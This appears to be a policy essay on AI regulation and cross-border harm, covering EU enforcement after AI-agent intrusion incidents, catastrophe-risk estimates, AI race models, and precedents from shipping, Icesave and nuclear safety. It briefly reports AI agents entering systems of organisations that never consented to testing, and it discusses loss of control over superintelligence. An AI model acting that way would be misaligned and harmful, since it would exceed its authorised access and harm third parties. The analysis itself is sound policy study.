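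Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the EU's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Lawyers told journalists that an exemption puts testing beyond the reach of the EU's AI Act.

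Others read the law more broadly. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, argues that the exemption ends once a company starts using a system internally, and that the Act can also apply when people in the EU use the output of an internal system located outside it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

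Even on the broad reading, the EU could not stop the harm at a border. It could make developers take precautions and explain their failures, and it has some power over companies that want to sell in Europe. These measures depend on the developer cooperating or the EU learning of a problem another way. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

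Other governments could ground the 737 MAX because everyone knew two aircraft had crashed. If neither the victim nor its government notices an AI agent's intrusion, as happened for months in Anthropic's case, they have no reason to act.

### Is severe cross-border harm only a forecast?

The known incidents did little damage compared with an air crash or a contaminated medicine, and nobody has shown that an AI system can cause a global disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that many catastrophe scenarios depend on capabilities that no system has yet demonstrated, or on conditions that may never arise. To become a catastrophe, a failure would have to cause serious effects, spread widely and defeat attempts to stop it. Evidence for one of these steps doesn't establish the others. Hugging Face, for instance, detected the intrusion and stopped it.

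Surveys of experts can't settle the matter. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Over three rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous reasons and could revise their answers. On average, they gave a 21.5 per cent chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments took no further precautions.

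Saeri and colleagues describe such figures as a summary of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies. Their definition of catastrophe covers very different events, including more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A disaster within a single country could meet either threshold, so the survey doesn't show how much of the harm would cross borders.

The objection is therefore right about how likely and severe the harm would be, but it is weaker against the claim about where the harm would fall. That claim depends on how the harm spreads, for which there is better evidence. Criminals already use AI against people in other countries, and AI agents have entered the systems of organisations that never agreed to a test. More capable agents could presumably reach systems in other countries the same way.

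Regulators also routinely act on forecasts. American nuclear regulators, for example, consider the estimated chance of damage to a reactor's core, without waiting for enough accidents to measure it. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA's analysts predicted more, and the agency's mistake was to trust an estimate that made waiting look reasonable. Waiting could do even more harm with an open model, because a regulator that changed its mind could not recall the model. But Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may end up with rules that don't work.

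How much this should worry a relying state depends on probabilities that nobody can yet measure well. Suppose a model will do $1 billion of ordinary harm worldwide and might also cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. Suppose too that a country would bear the same share of both, and that refusing the model would protect it from the ordinary harm but not from the catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, the expected catastrophic harm worldwide is $100 million, and the country could avoid about 91 per cent of its total expected harm by refusing the model. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected catastrophic harm is $10 billion, and refusal would avoid only about 9 per cent.

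## Does a shared catastrophe give the approving state reason enough to be careful?

A catastrophe that reached every country would also kill people in the state that approved the system. On this view, a state's own exposure gives it more reason to be careful as the danger grows. A regulator that wrongly approves an aircraft endangers some of its own country's passengers, but one that wrongly approves an AI system capable of killing billions endangers its whole country, including its own staff and their children. If fear of a crash makes an aircraft regulator careful, fear of a global catastrophe should make an AI regulator much more careful.

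In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate the benefit to Americans alone of reducing the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Such an event would give each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying, so cutting its probability over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion if the benefit arrives in ten years and the government discounts it at 7 per cent a year.

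Shulman and Thornley list precautions against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that they expect to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk by at least that much. The size of the reduction is their own judgement, but if they are right, a government that cared only about Americans should pay for all of them.

Shulman and Thornley also conclude that the United States spends far too little on preventing catastrophes. This counts against the objection, because it means the government has failed to take precautions that would be worth the money for its own citizens. Self-interest also has a limit. If a precaution reduced the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points but cost $1 trillion, their cautious figures imply that the United States would not pay for it alone, although a group of countries sharing the cost would.

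### How much risk would a self-interested state accept?

Suppose that approving an AI system would bring the world 8 units of benefit, 5 of them to the approving state. A catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm worldwide, and the approving state would bear 400 of them, or 4 per cent, which is roughly the American share of the world's population. Under the approval rule, a self-interested state approves the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 5/400, or 1.25 per cent. If it counted everyone's gains and losses, it would approve only if the chance were below 8/10,000, or 0.08 per cent.

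The 400 units the state counts include the deaths of all its own people. But it ignores the other 9,600, so it accepts almost 16 times as much risk as the world should.

The size of the gap depends on how the benefits and the harm are divided:

| Version of the example | Highest risk the state accepts | Highest risk the world should accept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.25% | 0.08% | 15.6 |
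| The catastrophe is ten times as costly | 0.125% | 0.008% | 15.6 |
| The state gets 1 of the 8 units of benefit | 0.25% | 0.08% | 3.1 |
| A quarter of the harm falls on the state | 0.2% | 0.08% | 2.5 |
| The state gets 4% of the benefit | 0.08% | 0.08% | 1 |

A worse catastrophe makes the state stricter, but it doesn't narrow the gap, because the world should become stricter too. The gap closes only when the state's share of the benefits equals its share of the harm, as in Beck and colleagues' model of bank supervision. In the fourth row, we measure the harm in lost output instead of lives. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output.

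The gap matters only when a risk is low enough for the state to accept but too high for the world as a whole. If a system has a 5 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, a self-interested state refuses it, and everyone else benefits. At 1 per cent the state approves it, even though the world as a whole would be better off without it. Such risks also add up. A state that approved 20 systems, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, would run about an 18 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

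The units in this example are arbitrary, but Shulman and Thornley's figures imply that a global catastrophe would cost Americans about $1,270 trillion before discounting. A self-interested American government would therefore accept a 1.25 per cent risk only for a benefit of at least about $16 trillion. For a model worth $100 billion to Americans, it would accept a risk of at most about 1 in 12,700, so the objection is right that self-interest alone would justify a strict standard. If the benefits and harm were divided as in the example, the world's limit would be about 1 in 200,000, but no existing test of an AI model could distinguish that risk from 1 in 12,700.

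### What if a rival goes ahead anyway?

The approval rule treats refusal as safe, but a state may think refusal is dangerous if a rival could build the same system. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine the United States about to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The government sees a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of the system, which would threaten human survival. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that, if it holds back, China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain military dominance. If the government considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad, it goes ahead, because that carries the lower risk.

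Exposure to the catastrophe cannot prevent this decision, because the government is already counting the deaths of all its own people. But the decision greatly increases the danger to everyone else. If China would be just as likely to lose control, the chance of losing control is 2 per cent (a tenth of 20 per cent) if the United States holds back and 10 per cent if it goes ahead. A country that cared little which of the two powers was dominant would face five times the danger for little gain.

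The choice depends heavily on how bad the government thinks losing would be. On the same assumption about China, it would hold back if it considered Chinese dominance less than about 44 per cent as bad as extinction. A government that thought the two equally bad would still hold back if it put the chance of China going ahead below 10 per cent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an American government that assumed China was racing could take a huge risk to beat a rival that was not.

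### How racing wears down precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, set at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

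Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A fully hostile team, with an enmity of 1, considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is

1 − (maximum skill) / (enmity × number of teams),

or zero if that figure is negative. With a maximum skill of 1, two fully hostile teams run a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and five run an 80 per cent chance. If two teams are only half as hostile, the risk disappears.

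The teams can become more reckless when they know more about their skill levels. If the maximum skill is 2, two fully hostile teams that know neither skill level take no risk. The chance of disaster rises to 33 per cent if each knows its own skill, and to 42 per cent if each also knows the other's, because a leader with a close rival gives up safety to stay ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

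Every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model loses everything in a disaster, but the teams still take large risks. Real states might be more careful, because they can choose not to race and can consider a disaster much worse than a rival's victory.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) allows for both possibilities. In its model, two states compete to use a new technology, and both would rather lose than suffer a disaster. In each round, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the strongest version it can build. Using the strongest version gives it the best chance of winning but also carries the highest risk of disaster. A state that waits may learn how to use the technology more safely, but its rival may act first.

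If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, the trailing state avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is not far behind, it cuts corners. In that case, a close race is safer than one with a clear leader.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making the technology safer can increase the overall danger. Suppose a state uses a weak version with a 2 per cent chance of disaster because the strong one has a 10 per cent chance. If engineers reduce the strong version's risk to 5 per cent, the state may switch to it, raising the danger from 2 per cent to 5. A relying state therefore can't assume that better safety methods in the approving state reduce the overall danger.

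### Could self-interest prevent a race?

Katzke and Futerman think that well-informed states should avoid racing, despite their own example. People who favour a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but such an advantage would also make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that saw the project nearing completion would have a strong reason to attack it. If the system could defeat any army, losing control of it would be disastrous for its makers too. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overturn their own democracy.

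Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, meaning that each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too, so even imperfect inspections might give it enough confidence to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that a leader can sometimes persuade a laggard to give up a dangerous technology by sharing other discoveries with it.

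Whether states face a trust dilemma depends on what they think they could win or lose. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two states that each choose whether to speed up at the expense of safety. Each weighs the value of a better chance of coming first against the harm it would suffer from the greater danger. If the harm is larger, both can hold back and neither has a reason to cheat. If it is smaller, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the governments in Costinot's model, and both speed up.

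Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give equations for how much worse a catastrophe would have to be than losing the race for states to hold back. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and there is little doubt about what it takes to build the system, holding back together becomes stable once each state thinks the harm it would suffer in a catastrophe is about 1.6 times its gain from winning safely. Above about 8.9 times, each state holds back whatever the other does. If governments consider extinction far worse than losing, and believe the risk is this high, self-interest could be enough to stop them from racing.

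But these models count only the harm to the racing states. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), calculates how likely disaster must be before two rivals have reason to hold back together. The threshold is 10 per cent if disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. In the example of the 5 and 400 units, disaster is 80 times as bad, so the threshold is about 1.2 per cent. Two self-interested rivals could therefore run risks well above the world's limit of 0.08 per cent, even if they trusted each other completely. Abraham and colleagues add that one country may be better than another at passing the risks on to others, which would make it more willing to speed up.

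### Disagreement and short horizons

These limits are useful only if a government knows roughly how likely a catastrophe is. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent existential risk from AI over the next century, and a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. According to the LessWrong post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run AI companies, have both given figures of 10 per cent or more, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said only that the risk is "not zero". These estimates are for AI in general, so a regulator would have to judge how much a particular model adds to the risk.

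If the state in the example underestimates the risk tenfold, it will accept a true risk of up to 12.5 per cent, more than 150 times the world's limit. It might be quicker to believe a low estimate if approval would bring it a large profit.

The problem gets worse when several states can build the same system, because the state that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. Suppose five states could each build a system that none of them should approve, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of underestimating the risk enough to approve it. The chance that at least one approves it is 41 per cent.

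A government may also give little weight to harm that would come after it leaves office. Roussel and colleagues point out that a party trying to keep the American presidency has to win an election every four years, which can favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interests. Suppose the benefits in the example arrive within four years, while the risk of catastrophe is spread evenly over twenty. A president who ignored everything after a single term would count only a fifth of the risk, and so would accept up to 6.25 per cent instead of 1.25. Ordinary discounting at 7 per cent a year has a smaller effect. Harm ten years away counts for about half as much, so the limit would rise to about 2.5 per cent.

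Fear of blame would also do less to keep officials careful, because a catastrophe that killed most people would leave few survivors to blame them for approving the system.

### What governments and companies did in 2026

Fear of a rival clearly influenced American policy. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States would keep its lead over China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how officials and companies use this fear to argue against safety rules. Abiri answers that AI leads don't last, since the gap in performance between American and Chinese models fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. If winners keep their lead only briefly, states have less reason to take risks to win. That could change if AI began to improve itself very quickly, which Rendall and colleagues think is possible.

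Many people inside the companies wanted to slow down. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company used a much stronger model to help build the next one.

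This is roughly how people would behave in a trust dilemma. A global catastrophe would endanger them too, but they mostly asked for measures that would also apply to their competitors. Anthropic did act alone once, when it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American companies were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models were eroding their commercial advantage. Strict rules could help an established company if smaller competitors struggled to comply. But a company can profit from a warning that is also true, so suspicion about its motives doesn't help us much in judging the size of the danger. The six-week delay is better evidence of concern than the warnings,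 because Anthropic gave up something by waiting, though not a great deal.

The American government would suffer in the same catastrophe, but it relied mainly on voluntary measures. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes Trump's June order for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The order focuses on cybersecurity and rejects mandatory licensing.

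The US and China cooperated to some extent. GCSP reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in May that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. In November, after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, who reported both statements in *The AI arms race has a new front*, noted that Trump gave no details.

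Defenders of the exposure argument would expect the two governments to discuss guardrails, since both have reason to fear uncontrolled AI and terrorists with biological weapons. But governments can discuss guardrails without giving anything up, and unless the terms are published, other countries can't tell whether either government has agreed to do so.

### Which harms leave the incentive intact?

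The approving state has almost its usual reason to be careful about ordinary harm to users, such as bad medical advice, if its share of the users is close to its share of the benefits. If most of the profit goes to that state while most of the users are abroad, its incentive weakens, as it did with the 737 MAX.

Self-interest also gives a government fairly good reason to be careful when a catastrophe would be global and is likely. A government that saw a 5 per cent chance of a system destroying its own society would have good reason to refuse approval, unless it feared a rival more. Self-interest is a weaker safeguard when the chance is small, because the government may accept a risk that is worthwhile for its own people but far too high for the world.

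The approving state has the least incentive to be careful when severe harm would fall mostly on other countries, as in a cyberattack on foreign targets. A rich approving state might also protect most of its own people from an engineered disease with vaccines and good hospitals, while poorer countries could not. Suppose such an outbreak did 10,000 units of harm worldwide, as before, but only 0.5 per cent of it fell on the approving state. That state would bear 50 units of harm instead of 400. To gain its 5 units of benefit, it would accept a risk of up to 10 per cent, which is 125 times the limit for the world as a whole.

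## What have states done when another country's lax oversight could harm them?

Governments have long had to deal with foreign regulators whose mistakes would mostly hurt people in other countries. Oil from a tanker that the Bahamas certified has washed up in Spain, a bank that Iceland supervised has lost the savings of Dutch families, and a reactor accident has contaminated farms in a country that has no reactors. Each time, other countries had to decide how far to keep trusting the state responsible.

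### How a ship gets its certificates

A ship's flag state is the country where its owner registers it. The flag state must ensure that the ship meets international treaties on safety and pollution, and it issues certificates that other countries generally accept. Owners can often register a ship in a country they have no other connection to, and many choose a country for its low fees and taxes.

A flag state may authorise "recognized organizations" to carry out the required ship surveys for it, as Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published* explains. Most of these are classification societies, private bodies that inspect hulls and machinery and charge the shipowner for the inspection.

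A flag state therefore earns fees from ships that may never come near its shores. We would expect such a state to oversee them leniently, based on Beck and colleagues' model of bank supervision.

Oil from two tanker wrecks polluted the coasts of western Europe but did not reach the countries where the ships were registered. In December 1999 the Erika, registered in Malta, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, which polluted some 400 kilometres of French coast. In November 2002 the Prestige, registered in the Bahamas, sank off north-western Spain and released about 63,000 tonnes, which reached Spain, France and Portugal.

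France had a chance to stop the Erika when it loaded its cargo at Dunkirk a few days before the spill, so the damage to France was exported harm. The Prestige was sailing past Spain on its way from the Baltic to Singapore, so Spain had no chance to stop it, and the damage from its oil was spillover harm.

Neither flag state paid for the damage. Compensation came from the shipowners' insurers and an international fund financed by oil importers, but a treaty capped the total at about €185 million for the Erika and €172 million for the Prestige. Spain's Supreme Court later put the compensation due for the Prestige at about €1.6 billion. French courts convicted the Erika's owner, its manager, the oil company that had chartered it (Total) and the Italian classification society that had certified it (RINA). Spain sued the Prestige's classification society in New York and lost.

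### Checking ships when they arrive

European countries had begun coordinating their inspections of foreign ships in 1982, after an earlier tanker disaster off Brittany. Their agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), now has 27 active members, including Canada.

A port inspector briefly reviews the flag state's approval of a ship, without repeating the flag state's work. The inspector looks at the certificates and walks around the ship, and normally accepts valid certificates unless there are clear grounds to think the ship doesn't match them. If there are, the inspector examines the ship in more detail and can detain it until the owner fixes the dangerous faults. Members can ban a ship that they have detained repeatedly.

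Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found at least one fault in 9,879 inspections (60 per cent), detained ships in 688 (about 4 per cent), and issued 19 bans. Inspectors under a parallel agreement in Asia and the Pacific, the Tokyo MoU, carried out another 35,546 inspections that year, according to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*.

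The members share their results and use them to rank flag states over three years. Forty flags are on the white list of good performers, 19 on the grey list and 10 on the black list. Ships from a white-list flag can qualify as low-risk if the flag state has also undergone an international audit. Inspectors board low-risk ships every two or three years and high-risk ships every five or six months. The members also rank recognized organizations, and IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern in Paris MoU Annual Report 2025* notes that these rankings are used in each ship's risk profile.

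Frequent inspections and detentions delay ships and cost owners money, so a flag state with a bad record may lose customers. This gives it a commercial reason to care about harm from oil spills on distant coasts, although the oil would never reach its own.

Malta and the Bahamas are now on the white list. Between 2023 and 2025, inspectors detained Maltese ships in 2.8 per cent of inspections, Bahamian ships in 2.5 per cent and Cameroonian ships in 32 per cent.

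Luxembourg is a better test of the exposure argument because it has no coast for an oil spill to reach. If exposure made flag states careful, Luxembourg should be among the worst, but inspectors detained only one of its ships in 217 inspections, a lower rate than the United Kingdom's 19 in 696. The comparison is rough, since the rates also depend on the age of the ships and on which owners a flag attracts. Still, a country can evidently run a good register without a coast to protect.

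Port inspection has limits. A short visit may not reveal corrosion inside a tank full of oil. Nor does it directly protect a country from ships that pass without calling at its ports, as the Prestige did off Spain. Inspections in other countries can help, because a ship detained in Rotterdam can't sail past Spain until it is released. But the Paris MoU warns that substandard ships are passing through its members' coastal waters without making port calls, and that false flags and fraudulent certificates are a growing problem. Its detention rate is also higher than before the pandemic, for reasons it hasn't been able to identify.

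After the two spills, European governments stopped leaving some decisions to flag states. The EU tightened its supervision of classification societies, sped up the phase-out of single-hull tankers, and banned them from bringing heavy fuel oil into its ports. France and Spain also began ordering older single-hull tankers carrying this oil to stay 200 nautical miles from their coasts, even though foreign ships generally have a right to pass through those waters.

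Countries still accept each other's certificates for ships, but with checks. This is fairly safe because inspectors can look at most ships before they do any damage.

### Icesave

In banking, countries recognised each other's oversight with fewer checks. Icesave was an online savings account that the Icelandic bank Landsbanki offered in Britain from October 2006 and in the Netherlands from May 2008. Landsbanki ran it through branches, which are legally part of the parent bank. It could have used subsidiaries, which are separate companies that the host country licenses and supervises.

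The choice mattered because Europe's system of home-country supervision also covers Iceland, which is not in the EU. Under the rules quoted in the EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2013), Iceland's Financial Supervisory Authority (FME) had to monitor the branches' solvency. Britain's regulator was supposed to check that the London branch had enough ready cash, but it had agreed to leave much of that to Iceland too.

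After the crash, Iceland's parliament set up a Special Investigation Commission. Its *Deposits in Financial Institutions in Branches Abroad* (2010) found that Landsbanki had chosen a branch in London rather than a subsidiary so that it could move savers' money to other parts of the group. British rules would have restricted such transfers from a subsidiary.

British deposits in Icesave grew from £774.5 million at the end of 2006 to a peak of £4.9 billion in January 2008. By the middle of 2007, Landsbanki's London branch held about £5.5 billion, including deposits from companies and public bodies, while Iceland's central bank had £1.2 billion in foreign currency. If British savers had all withdrawn their money, Iceland could not have lent Landsbanki enough pounds to pay them.

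The commission found no sign that Icelandic regulators had assessed the risk that the Icesave accounts posed to Iceland itself. That risk was enormous. By March 2009, 93 per cent of the country's commercial banking sector had failed, and Iceland had borrowed from the International Monetary Fund and restricted the movement of money abroad. Beck and colleagues were probably right that foreign deposits gave the supervisors a reason to be lenient, but a supervisor concerned only with Icelanders should still have worried about Icesave.

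### What Britain and the Netherlands could do

British and Dutch officials saw the danger months before the collapse. By March 2008, the British regulator was pressing Landsbanki to move Icesave into a British subsidiary, along with enough assets to back the deposits. Landsbanki agreed in principle. In September, an Icelandic delegation asked Britain to let the subsidiary start without enough assets. The commission says this would have left the British to bear any resulting loss. Landsbanki was still negotiating the move in October.

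The Dutch central bank had even less time. Within seven weeks of opening, Icesave had 47,000 Dutch customers and more than €500 million in deposits. On 14 August the central bank told Landsbanki that it would not tolerate further growth. The Dutch cited the weakness of Iceland's deposit guarantee fund and central bank, but an FME official later told the commission that they had no legal power to stop Landsbanki on those grounds.

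The FME replied to the Dutch the next day that "Landsbanki's business is healthy, capital levels are strong". Landsbanki collapsed less than eight weeks later. FME officials told the commission that they had relied on the bank's good half-year results, so they may well have believed what they wrote. The Dutch authorities doubted the FME's judgement but could not stop their savers from putting more money at risk. Dutch deposits in the bank rose from €1.2 billion in late August to €1.7 billion at the end of September.

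Savers in both countries lost access to their accounts on 6 October 2008. Two days later, Britain used an anti-terrorism law to freeze Landsbanki's assets. Iceland, which had supervised the bank, protected its own savers first by moving domestic deposits to a new state-owned bank and leaving the foreign ones behind.

The host governments paid most of the other depositors. According to City AM's *£4.5bn to Icesave customers says compensation fund*, 228,516 British customers received more than £4.5 billion. The Dutch government covered up to €100,000 per depositor.

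Both governments eventually got this money back from what was left of Landsbanki. DutchNews' *Finance ministry sells Landsbanki debt to clear Icesave loan* (2014) reports that the Netherlands had recovered the full amount, but not the interest, by August 2014. Britain received its final payment in January 2016, according to HM Treasury's *UK authorities receive final payment from Icesave* (2016). Iceland's emergency law had put depositors ahead of the bank's other creditors, so investors who had lent Landsbanki money bore much of the loss.

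### Who had to pay?

Before the recoveries came in, Britain and the Netherlands wanted the Icelandic state to guarantee repayment of at least the minimum that Iceland's deposit fund owed each saver. Under one agreement, Iceland would have guaranteed a loan of €3.8 billion, or about €12,000 for every person in the country. Icelandic voters rejected it in March 2010 by 98 per cent to 2, and rejected another agreement in April 2011 by 60 per cent to 40.

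The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks that Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein follow the European rules that apply to them, then took Iceland to court. It argued that Iceland had to make sure each depositor received the €20,000 minimum required by European law, using public money as a last resort.

The EFTA Court dismissed the case in January 2013. It held that the law required a state to set up a guarantee scheme, which banks were supposed to fund, and to supervise it properly. The law did not require the state to step in when a crisis overwhelmed the whole banking system. The court also noted that too much protection could encourage banks to take risks.

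The judgment left host countries in a poor position, because Iceland had the power to supervise the branches but European law did not require it to pay when the guarantee fund ran out. A rule requiring the supervising state to pay would have given it more reason to be careful. But the rule would have helped host countries only if the state could pay, and Iceland could hardly have paid quickly in the autumn of 2008.

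The EU had already changed the law in 2009, raising the minimum guarantee in stages to €100,000 and rewording the rule so that member states themselves had to ensure the coverage. The court left open whether the new wording would require a state to pay in a crisis as large as Iceland's.

### How host countries treat foreign branches now

Adair Turner, who then chaired Britain's financial regulator, argued in 2009 that the old arrangement could not continue. He said that either Europe needed stronger common supervision or host countries needed more power over the branches of foreign banks.

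Most EU countries chose common supervision of banks. Since 2014 the European Central Bank has directly supervised the largest banks in the eurozone, so their home countries no longer have the final say on whether they are sound. Banks can still open branches across the EU without a new licence.

Britain gave its own regulator more control. Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/25* (2025) sets out when it generally expects a foreign bank to use a British subsidiary. The limits apply to the deposits of individuals and small companies:

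| What a foreign branch holds in Britain | Limit |
|---|---|
| Instant-access deposits that Britain's guarantee scheme covers | £130 million |
| All deposits that the scheme covers | £650 million |
| Instant-access deposits, whether covered or not | £300 million |
| Customers who use their accounts for everyday payments | 5,000 |

The regulator introduced the first deposit limit, £100 million, in 2014. It added the £300 million limit after Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary failed in 2023. The regulator says that failure showed that authorities have more information and better tools when a failing bank is a subsidiary. The limits are not absolute, and a bank with mainly wealthy customers may be able to exceed them.

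On the day Landsbanki's London branch closed, its Icesave instant-access accounts still held £1.5 billion, five times the level at which Britain would now expect such a bank to set up a subsidiary. The host regulator would supervise that subsidiary directly and could restrict how much money it sent home.

So recognition survived in banking too, but it changed. EU countries kept it but gave a shared institution the job of supervising the biggest banks. Britain stopped relying mainly on supervisors in their home countries to oversee foreign banks that take a lot of ordinary people's savings.

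### Reactors on the other side of the border

A country can turn a ship away from its ports or stop a bank from opening a branch, but it cannot keep out the effects of a reactor accident abroad. Austria voted against nuclear power in a 1978 referendum and never started up the plant it had already built at Zwentendorf. In 1986 the fallout from Chernobyl, more than 1,000 kilometres away, made Austria one of the most contaminated countries in western Europe.

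Belarus built a nuclear plant at Astravets, about 50 kilometres from Lithuania's capital, Vilnius. Lithuania declared the plant unsafe and stopped buying Belarusian electricity when the plant started up in 2020. That deprived Belarus of some income but would not protect anyone in Vilnius from an accident.

Each state licenses the nuclear reactors on its own territory, and its neighbours have no veto. The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on environmental assessment, requires a government to consult its neighbours before it approves a project that could harm them. In 2019 the treaty's members found that Belarus had breached it in choosing the site for its nuclear plant at Astravets, but Belarus finished the plant anyway.

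Countries near a foreign nuclear plant could not protect themselves by refusing to recognise its licence, because they had no product to keep out. EU law has also required them to respect a foreign licence. When Austrian landowners sued over radiation from the Czech plant at Temelín, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2009 that Austrian courts could not disregard the Czech licence if they would have respected an Austrian one.

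### What countries added after Chernobyl

Chernobyl is evidence against the exposure argument, because the Soviet Union suffered most of the harm. It evacuated more than 100,000 of its own people in 1986, and the 28 people who died of acute radiation sickness that year were Soviet workers and firefighters. Soviet specialists had known since 1983 that inserting the control rods in this type of reactor could briefly increase its power. Despite the danger to their own country, secrecy and pressure to produce electricity kept them from fixing the fault or properly warning the operators.

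The harm abroad was smaller but lasted a long time. Britain restricted the movement and sale of sheep on nearly 10,000 farms and lifted the last restrictions only in 2012.

The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident two days after it happened, and only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Within months, governments agreed on a treaty requiring states to notify others promptly of nuclear accidents whose effects could cross their borders. Early warning lets neighbouring countries keep people indoors and stop contaminated food from reaching shops, but it does not prevent the accident.

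The treaty also depends on the state admitting that an accident has happened. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, at levels too low to harm people there. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex, Mayak. Russia denied that there had been an accident.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came into force in 1996, is meant to prevent accidents. Every three years, each member reports on the safety of its nuclear plants and on its regulator. Other members send questions, and they discuss the answers at a closed meeting. Members also promise to keep their regulators separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. But the convention gives them no right to inspect each other's reactors and sets no penalties.

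Peer reviewers can also be too lenient. In 2007 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Japan, whose nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The team considered the regulator effectively independent and suggested that the law make its independence clearer. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, an investigation for Japan's parliament concluded that the industry had captured its regulators.

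Switzerland then proposed amending the convention so that members would have to upgrade older plants to prevent long-term contamination. Other members would not accept a binding amendment, and in 2015 they adopted a declaration of principles instead.

The EU had more success when it could offer membership. As a condition of joining, it required Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria to close their riskiest Soviet-designed reactors, and all three did. Lithuania shut down its last one, a Chernobyl-type reactor at Ignalina, in 2009. This kind of pressure works only on a government that wants something its neighbours can withhold, and Belarus was not trying to join the EU.

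Liability treaties could make a state or its nuclear industry pay for more of the harm it causes abroad. Two already existed at the time of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, but the Soviet Union belonged to neither and paid other countries no compensation. In 1988 governments linked the two treaties so that victims in countries belonging to one could claim under the other, and later amendments raised the amounts available for compensation.

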